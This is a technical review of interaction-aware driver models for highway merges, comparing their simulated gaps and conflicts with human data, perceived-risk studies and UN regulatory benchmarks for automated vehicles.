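In the 2024 simulations, complete standstills happened for one pair, though they never happened with the participants. The cars were due to arrive at the same time, and the left car was 0.8 metres per second faster. The standstills happened because the left driver, after accelerating to go first, changed strategy in response to the right car's behaviour and braked when the right driver had already begun to yield.

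In scenario B, both drivers were braking, and the conflict ended when one of them changed strategy and stopped braking. Here the drivers had already begun to do opposite things, so the same kind of change undid their agreement.

The right driver responds late because the 2024 model forecasts the other car's motion from its average acceleration over the past four seconds. Suppose the left driver accelerates at 1 m/s² for a second and then brakes at 1 m/s² for a second. The average is zero, so the right driver expects the left car to keep its current speed and sees no reason to stop braking. If the left driver brakes for four more seconds, the forecast position will be wrong by 8 metres.

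People had similar misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a collision or a smaller change of speed. Siebinga and colleagues say these rare cases need closer study. In the simulator, a standstill is better than a crash, but at the end of a highway ramp, the car would have to merge into fast traffic from a stop.

An engineer could look for this pattern in a controller's logs. It has three signs, in this order:

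1. The other car changes speed in a way that suits the automated car's plan, for example by braking when the automated car is accelerating to go first.
2. Within a second or two, the automated car switches between going first and going second.
3. Both cars are then braking, or both accelerating, and would still collide if they held their current speeds.

The third sign alone is not enough, because two cars may briefly brake together in an ordinary merge, as they did in scenario B. A long conflict resolution time, or one that restarts after the conflict seemed over, is a useful first filter for such runs among thousands of simulations.

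The controller could prevent the problem by checking, before it abandons a plan, whether the other car has already begun to cooperate. It would then switch only if the old plan had become unsafe even with that cooperation. Giving more weight to the most recent accelerations would also help the belief reflect the other driver's plan sooner, but the controller would react more often to brief, meaningless changes of speed.

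### The same conflict on a highway ramp

The 2025 model adds steering and a more realistic road, with a 300-metre merge lane beside a through lane. Siebinga and colleagues start the merging car 130 metres before the end of its lane. The through-lane car starts 20, 30 or 40 metres behind it, travelling at 100 km/h. The merging car starts 20, 30 or 40 km/h slower, and both drivers want to drive at 100 km/h. They simulated each of the nine combinations of gap and speed difference 100 times, with slightly different risk thresholds.

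The table shows roughly where conflicts occur. It gives the merging car's position relative to the through-lane car at the end of the ramp, assuming that the merging car accelerates at its maximum of 1.5 m/s² and the through-lane car holds its speed.

| Gap at the start | Merging car starts at 80 km/h | At 70 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m ahead | Alongside | 11 m behind |
| 30 m | 20 m ahead | 7 m ahead | 1 m behind |
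| 40 m | 30 m ahead | 17 m ahead | Ahead, bumpers almost touching |

In most of these cases, the speeds and distances favour one order, and the merging driver can fit in without help. This agrees with the simulations, in which the through-lane car held its speed more than 700 times. It slowed down for the merging car most often in the bottom right case, which has the largest gap and the largest speed difference. There, even at maximum acceleration, the merging car can only barely get ahead unless the through-lane driver gives way.

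Sometimes the through-lane driver still perceived a high risk after the merging car had joined behind, and sped up instead to reduce it.

Whenever either car changed speed, it again did so in blocks of constant acceleration, even though the optimiser, unlike the one in the 2024 model, could set a different acceleration at each of 350 moments.

The merging car usually changed lanes towards the end of the ramp. In two of the 900 simulations, it began to change lanes, returned to the ramp and tried again. Human drivers do this too, on real highways and in simulators. Two cases are too few to tell whether the model does it as often as people do, or for the same reasons.

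### Where the highway model and people disagree

Siebinga and colleagues compared the model's order of merging with that of people in a 2011 driving-simulator study by Baumann and colleagues, which used the same nine combinations of gap and speed. For both the model and the people, the merging driver went first more often when the initial gap was larger and less often when the speed difference was larger. But in three of the nine conditions, how often the merging driver went first differed substantially between the two.

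The reason may be that people gave the speed difference about 3.4 times as much weight, relative to the gap, as the model did. The regression coefficients for the gap and the speed difference were 0.27 and −1.27 for people, and 0.42 and −0.58 for the model. The 2024 model also gave speed too little weight in a comparison with other people on another track. A vehicle that uses either model to predict which car will go first should probably rely on it least when the cars' speeds differ a lot.

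Siebinga and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative because participants in the 2011 study made a single decision about whether to merge ahead, with no other driver who could respond. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing that decision with a negotiation.

The result also depends heavily on how much error the researchers add to each driver's perception of the other car. Small errors matter because in some conflicts the bumpers would almost touch, so a difference of one metre can change who goes first. Under the earlier assumptions about its belief, the model can first reach its risk threshold about 2.4 seconds ahead. Over that time, an error of 0.3 m/s in perceived speed shifts the forecast by 0.7 metres, and an error of 0.1 m/s² in perceived acceleration shifts it by another 0.3 metres.

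That sensitivity complicates prediction. An automated car could estimate the probability that the other driver yields by running the model many times with random errors and counting how often the driver yields. But the estimate would depend on the error level, which the researchers tuned by hand. Developers would need to calibrate that level against recorded merges before the car relied on the estimate.

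### What nobody has tested yet

All published CEI simulations contain exactly two cars. In his thesis, Siebinga named handling more vehicles and full control of the car as a major open challenge. The highway model has since addressed only full control, by adding steering.

In the preprint of their 2023 paper, Siebinga and colleagues argue that the framework can handle any number of drivers without a redesign, because every car's movements are visible to everyone nearby. This holds for the communication, but the belief would need more work because the models forecast each car from its own motion alone. If a lorry is following the through-lane car closely, that car's driver may be unwilling to brake, and a merging driver who ignores the lorry may wrongly expect them to make room. With several cars in the through lane, the merging driver must also choose among gaps, each depending on a different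 pair of drivers.

Suitable data are also scarce. Recordings of real highways usually show many cars interacting at once, which makes it hard to isolate a negotiation between two. Siebinga and colleagues say they would need either a large new dataset of one-on-one merges or a model that can handle the existing crowded recordings. For the simpler simulator task, they suggest an experiment with real cars on a test track as an intermediate step.

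Right of way is another gap in the evidence. Neither driver in each pair had it, and the highway model represents it only through a hand-picked difference in risk thresholds. The models also leave out indicators, although a driver who signals early may settle who goes first before either car changes speed.

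## How the safety margins compare with what people keep and expect

A gap can match what people keep in traffic and still feel too small to the driver behind. Either the gap people keep or the gap that feels large enough may be smaller than a regulator requires. The CEI models have mostly been compared with the gaps people keep.

### Gaps at low speed

In scenario A of the 2023 simulations, the left driver sped up slightly to widen a projected gap of 0.2 metres, and the headway was 6.4 metres when the right car reached the merge point. Siebinga and colleagues compare this with field measurements from three Dutch highway locations, where drivers merging at less than 60 km/h kept mean headways of 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 metres.

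The model correctly predicts that drivers leave extra room, since a driver who cared only about speed and effort would have kept the 0.2 metres. But it leaves much less room than people do, and comparing headways understates the difference because a headway includes the leader's length. With 4.5-metre cars, the model's gap is 1.9 metres, while the two smaller field means correspond to gaps of about 8 and 9 metres. The model's headway is therefore about half of those means, but its gap is less than a quarter of the corresponding gaps. People's headways also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 10.3 and 12.8 metres at those two locations, so some real merges were probably as tight as the simulated one.

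The 2023 model also keeps a distance when one car follows another along a straight road, although its planner does not penalize being close. The follower's preferred speed is 10% higher than the leader's, and it starts one second behind. In the example Siebinga and colleagues plot, the gap settles after about 100 metres. The settled gap grows linearly with speed, as it did in a field study of slow highway traffic. The model kept less distance than the people in that study, who kept about 12 to 23 metres over the same range of speeds.

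Siebinga and colleagues attribute the growth to the belief getting wider at higher speeds. Their published formulas do not support this, because the belief's standard deviation depends on how far ahead the driver is looking and how hard the other car might accelerate. Speed affects it only through a small drag term. A simpler explanation is that doubling the speeds in the test also doubled the starting gap and, because the follower always wanted to go 10% faster, the difference between the two preferred speeds. Repeating the test with a fixed speed difference would show whether the belief plays any part.

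In the model, the leading driver did more than the follower to maintain the gap, which a leader can do only by speeding up. Some human drivers also do this, but usually the follower makes room. An automated car that copied the model would tend to accelerate when tailgated. Siebinga and colleagues attribute the problem to equal risk thresholds and to a belief that treats the cars ahead and behind alike. The 2024 model's incentive functions partly address this by lowering the following driver's threshold.

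That later model, with thresholds fitted to 18 people in a simulator, comes much closer to human gaps. Excluding collisions, Siebinga and colleagues report a mean gap of 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 metres for the participants, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.09 to 0.51 metres. The fit did not use the gaps at the merge point, so the close match supports the model.

The match is much weaker in individual cases. In the one pair of drivers shown in detail, gaps ranged from 0 to 9 metres under the same starting condition. The correlation between the model's mean gaps and people's was limited, and the model overestimated some of the smaller gaps and underestimated some of the larger ones. A vehicle that used the model to forecast how much room a particular driver will leave might do little better than one that assumed the average gap.

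Matching these participants is also easier than matching road traffic. Their mean gap was about half the mean gaps at the two tighter Dutch locations, perhaps because the stakes were low.

### Joining a highway 3.4 metres behind another car

In the 2025 highway model, the mean headway was 7.8 metres when the merging car joined behind the through-lane car and 21.3 metres when it joined ahead. Siebinga and colleagues measured both as the merging car crossed the lane boundary. The simulated cars are 4.4 metres long, so the mean gaps between them were 3.4 and 16.9 metres.

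The time gap is the distance between two cars divided by the follower's speed. At 100 km/h, the two gaps equal 0.12 and 0.61 seconds. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and the leader brakes to a standstill, a follower that brakes equally hard avoids a collision only if it starts braking within the time gap, and no human driver can react in 0.12 seconds.

| | Follower's speed | Headway | Gap | Time gap |
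|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model, scenario A | 9 m/s | 6.4 m | 1.9 m | 0.21 s |
| 2024 simulator participants | About 10 m/s | 9.0 m | 4.5 m | 0.45 s |
| 2024 model | About 10 m/s | 9.3 m | 4.8 m | 0.48 s |
| Two tighter Dutch locations | Below 16.7 m/s | 12.6 and 13.4 m | About 8 and 9 m | About 0.5 s or more |
| 2025 model, merging behind | 27.8 m/s | 7.8 m | 3.4 m | 0.12 s |
| 2025 model, merging ahead | 27.8 m/s | 21.3 m | 16.9 m | 0.61 s |

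The Dutch gaps in the table assume a 4.5-metre leader, and the last two rows assume that the follower is already doing 100 km/h.

Drivers briefly accept small gaps when they merge. In field measurements by Daamen and colleagues, which Siebinga and colleagues use for comparison, the gaps start small and gradually increase, a pattern traffic researchers call relaxation. In both the field data and the model, gaps are smaller and vary less when the merging car joins behind.

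Siebinga and colleagues report that their model produces relaxation without being programmed to. Their evidence is the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if both held their speeds. It was low when the merging car crossed the boundary and rose over the next two seconds in all nine starting conditions. But time to collision also rises when the follower merely stops closing in, so this does not show that the gap recovers as it does on real roads.

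If both cars travel at the same steady speed with a gap of 3.4 metres, the model's perceived risk peaks at about 0.22, roughly three and a half seconds ahead. This calculation uses a comfortable acceleration of 1 m/s² and two equally weighted Gaussians, as assumed earlier for this model. The merging driver's threshold averages 0.625, so the perceived risk gives neither driver a reason to widen the gap. A vehicle using this model would need a separate rule for its following distance.

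In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive a simulated motorway among cars and automated trucks. When following closely, participants kept a median time gap of about 1.6 seconds. A model fitted to each driver put most of them between 1.0 and 2.4 seconds. At the study's typical speed of 26 metres per second, 1.6 seconds is about 41 metres, or twelve times the gap the highway model leaves just after merging behind another vehicle.

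People in the study also kept short gaps more often behind cars than behind trucks. They spent 28% of their time behind cars at gaps below 1.5 seconds, but only 13% of their time behind trucks. Once they were close, they followed both at nearly the same distance, so the difference was mostly in how often they got close. This pattern may not hold outside the simulator. Earlier studies on real roads found that drivers followed vans and light trucks more closely than cars, and people tend to underestimate distances in virtual-reality headsets like the one used here.

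Steady following distances are a poor guide to the risk of a rear-end conflict just after a merge. Excluding the stretches just before each merge, Chen and colleagues recorded 113 rear-end conflicts, defined as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. Of these, 100 occurred between an on-ramp and the next off-ramp, typically about 200 metres past the merge. The conflicts happened when a driver closed quickly on a slower vehicle, and the longer gaps drivers left behind trucks did not make them less common.

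### How long a small gap lasts

Two driving events may be equally alarming at their worst moments but feel very different overall if the gap to another car widens quickly in one and stays small in the other. He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, with 2,164 people who watched short video clips of motorway driving. They imagined using the automated car and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip, giving 141,628 ratings across 105 scripted events. The events included other cars merging in front, hard braking ahead, and the automated car merging.

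A single rating per clip does not show when the risk rose or fell, so He and colleagues estimated a continuous curve for each event. They assumed that every scripted manoeuvre produces a quick rise in perceived risk followed by a slower decline. They took the shape of that response from a separate simulator study, in which 25 people reported their perceived risk continuously on a handset, and adjusted its size until the curve fitted the ratings. In nine events held back for checking, the estimated curves differed from the handset reports by about 0.3 points on a 10-point scale. All nine involved a car that merged and then braked hard, so the method has been tested less on other manoeuvres.

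Two clips show why the curve is useful. In one, the automated car follows another closely throughout, and in the other, the car ahead brakes. Peak risk was similar, at 5.4 for the close following and 5.1 for the braking, but average risk was 5.4 and 2.8. A CEI model's perceived risk is also a peak, so it would not reflect this difference. To make passengers feel safe, an engineer would have to limit how long the car stays close to another as well as how close it gets.

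He and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. Shorter distances, higher speeds and a greater need to brake all raised the predicted risk. The network's predictions depended more on signs of immediate conflict, such as closing speed and required braking, while risk was rising, and more on spacing and speed while it was falling. People may form their impressions differently, but if they judge as the network does, a driver will care most about closing speed as a car merges and most about the remaining distance afterwards.

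The network's typical error on events left out of its training data was 0.51 points. Kolekar and colleagues' risk-field model had an error of 2.12 after He and colleagues refitted it to the same data. So a risk measure can produce human-like driving and still predict poorly how risky that driving feels. The same test would be worth running on the CEI collision probability.

The ratings reflect the perspective of someone inside the automated car. The driver whose lane it joins knows less about its plans, cannot control them, and may want more room.

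### How drivers experienced an automated car

The virtual-reality experiment by Scarì and colleagues examined the other driver's perspective. They argue that developers usually judge interaction-aware controllers by collisions, speed and efficiency, and overlook the people who have to interact with the car. They chose one measure from each of the four domains in their evaluation framework.

| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the experiment |
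|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | The driver's trust, comfort and sense of safety | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| Interaction perception | Whether the car's behaviour is understandable and socially appropriate | A questionnaire after the drives |
| Interaction effort | The mental and physical work of dealing with the car | Time spent looking at the other car |
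| Interaction ability | How well the car performs and adapts | Collisions, and who merged first |

The 20 participants, in ten pairs, each drove ten practice trials and then 40 recorded ones. They drove 20 of the recorded trials with their partner and 20 with the automated car, and in each set they were on the ramp for half the trials and in the through lane for the other half. Each vehicle held its speed automatically until the start of the merge lane, where the participants took over the pedals.

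Scarì and colleagues count 400 trials with the automated car and 400 between people, which gives collision rates of 2.75% (11 collisions) and 0.75% (three collisions). However, two participants shared every human–human drive, so the design implies only 200 separate drives and a rate of 1.5%. Scarì and colleagues conclude that the automated car did not significantly increase the risk of a collision, but with only 14 collisions in total, the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of the rate.

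The car in the through lane usually stayed ahead, whoever or whatever was driving it. When the participant was on the ramp, the type of partner made a significant difference (p = 0.024), apparently because participants merged ahead of the automated car less often than ahead of a human driver.

Scarì and colleagues found that participants looked longer at the automated car in both lanes. They interpret this as a sign of higher workload, assuming that people look longer at a car that is harder to understand. They measured total looking time from when participants took control until the merging car crossed the line. Longer merges would also have increased that total, so the share of time spent looking would be a useful second measure.

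At the end of the merge, participants reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, when the other car was automated. Scarì and colleagues give no significance test for this result, and in their discussion they mention the drop in feeling safe only for participants on the ramp.

In the questionnaire, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours behaved differently. They had not been told that the colours distinguished the automated cars from the human-driven ones. One participant described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and another thought that one of the automated cars did not know whether to accelerate or stop. Others called the automated cars aggressive.

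All 13 said they had changed their driving in response, though one only slightly. Seven became more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance or letting the automated car go first. Five instead tried to get ahead of it. An automated car that is hard to predict may therefore make the drivers around it less predictable too, so its belief about their plans would need to cover more possibilities.

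Several features of the experiment could have affected these answers. The simulated cars had no mirrors, the headsets were tiring, and asking about colours may have prompted participants to look for differences. Most participants were students or researchers at the university.

Scarì and colleagues had to retune the reward weights of Sadigh and colleagues' controller and give it a different vehicle model, so some of the skidding and jerky driving that participants described may be specific to this version. The results do not show how a controller with a belief and a risk threshold would perform, but they do give reasons to test one in the same way, especially since other drivers might also find a CEI controller's stepwise changes in acceleration abrupt.

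The experiment did not measure which gap felt safe. Scarì and colleagues list spatial comfort as part of the interaction effect and say researchers should check whether people want the same distance from an automated car as from a human driver. Earlier studies they cite found that drivers often follow automated vehicles more closely and accept shorter gaps, in many cases because they assume the vehicles are predictable. Drivers cannot adjust their distance for this reason if they do not know that a car is automated.

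### The gap required for an assisted lane change

For a car with driver assistance, UN Regulation 171 gives a formula for the room to leave in front of a vehicle in the target lane. The regulation covers systems that drive under human supervision, so it does not apply to a self-driving car, but it offers a concrete figure to compare with the models. If the vehicle behind is travelling at $u_r$ and the car changing lanes at $u_c$, in metres per second, the critical distance in metres is

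$$s = 1.4\,(u_r-u_c) + \frac{(u_r-u_c)^2}{2\times 3} + 1.0\,u_c.$$

The first term is the distance the driver behind closes during a 1.4-second reaction time. The second is the distance closed while that driver brakes at 3 m/s² to match the other car's speed. The third leaves a one-second time gap.

For a car merging at 80 km/h ahead of one travelling at 100 km/h, the formula gives 35 metres, and even when both travel at 100 km/h it gives 28 metres. The highway CEI model left an average of 16.9 metres when it merged ahead. The regulation measures the distance when the lane change starts, whereas Siebinga and colleagues measured it at the lane boundary, so the model's gap would have been somewhat larger at the start if the through-lane car was closing in.

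Some cars already on sale do not keep to the critical distance either. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) tested assisted lane changes on a busy highway near Nashville, where the UN rules do not apply. None of the three vehicles with enough data on safety margins followed the requirement. All three made lane changes that caused the driver behind to slow down, and one made a lane change that was rated in the researchers' simulation as hard for that driver to handle. Mattas and colleagues note that drivers temporarily accept smaller margins after a lane change, so the recorded braking may be milder than the simulated braking.

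### The regulator's careful driver

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first regulation for a system that fully takes over from the driver for part of a journey. It applies to automated lane-keeping on highways, now at up to 130 km/h. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), an early version, limited to 60 km/h, already set a minimum following distance that depends on speed.

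The regulation also requires the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that such a benchmark is useful because it is hard to prove that a system meets the target for accidents per hour in the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles. By simulating a careful driver in the same situation, engineers can test the system before the car is on the road.

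*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes the two driver models in the regulation's 2023 text. Engineers can use either model to judge whether a crash was preventable when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or when the vehicle ahead brakes. Both models can only brake. A merge corresponds to a cut-in, with the automated car in the through lane, so the benchmark tests how the automated car responds when another vehicle merges, not how much room it leaves when it merges itself.

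The first model uses fixed limits. It begins to detect a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then allows 0.4 seconds for recognising the risk and another 0.75 seconds for starting to brake. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

In the same merge, a car moves in at 80 km/h ahead of one doing 100 km/h, with the highway CEI model's average gap of 16.9 metres. The time to collision is three seconds, so the driver in the first model doesn't brake until the gap has shrunk to 11 metres, then brakes hard and stops closing in with about 7.5 metres to spare. The through-lane driver can therefore prevent a crash by this benchmark, but under the formula in Regulation 171 the merging car should have left twice as much room. A merge that passes the first benchmark can still be inconsiderate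 if it forces another driver into near-emergency braking.

The second benchmark, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates danger on a continuous scale. It checks whether the other vehicle is moving into its path and whether the distance is safe, then brakes in proportion to the danger, so it can slow down early and gently.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed the movements of both vehicles and replaced the driver with each model in turn.

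| Compared with the human driver, the model | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The three crashes matter because regulators would treat them as unpreventable, although ordinary drivers had prevented all three. The comparison included only near-crashes, which the human drivers had all kept from becoming crashes, so it does not show that the first model would crash more often than people in general. The model's late braking in 27 of the 38 cases is better evidence that it is not a careful driver. Olleja and colleagues consider the second model too careful, possibly because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. They recommend adding a better measure of urgency to both models and testing such models on near-crashes before using them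 in regulations.

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a vehicle passes. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) finds that the estimated probability of a careful driver preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model. It suggests tuning the models to how real people drive in a simulator. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) also questions the test situations, because the regulation describes each type with a fixed set of parameters without justifying the choice.

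Better driver models are in development. In August 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* reported that BERTHA, an EU-funded project, had produced models meant to represent the diversity of human driving. A CEI model covers both drivers in a merge, and its gaps are close to people's on average. But it reproduces ordinary driving, including collisions, and a regulator's benchmark has to represent a more careful driver.
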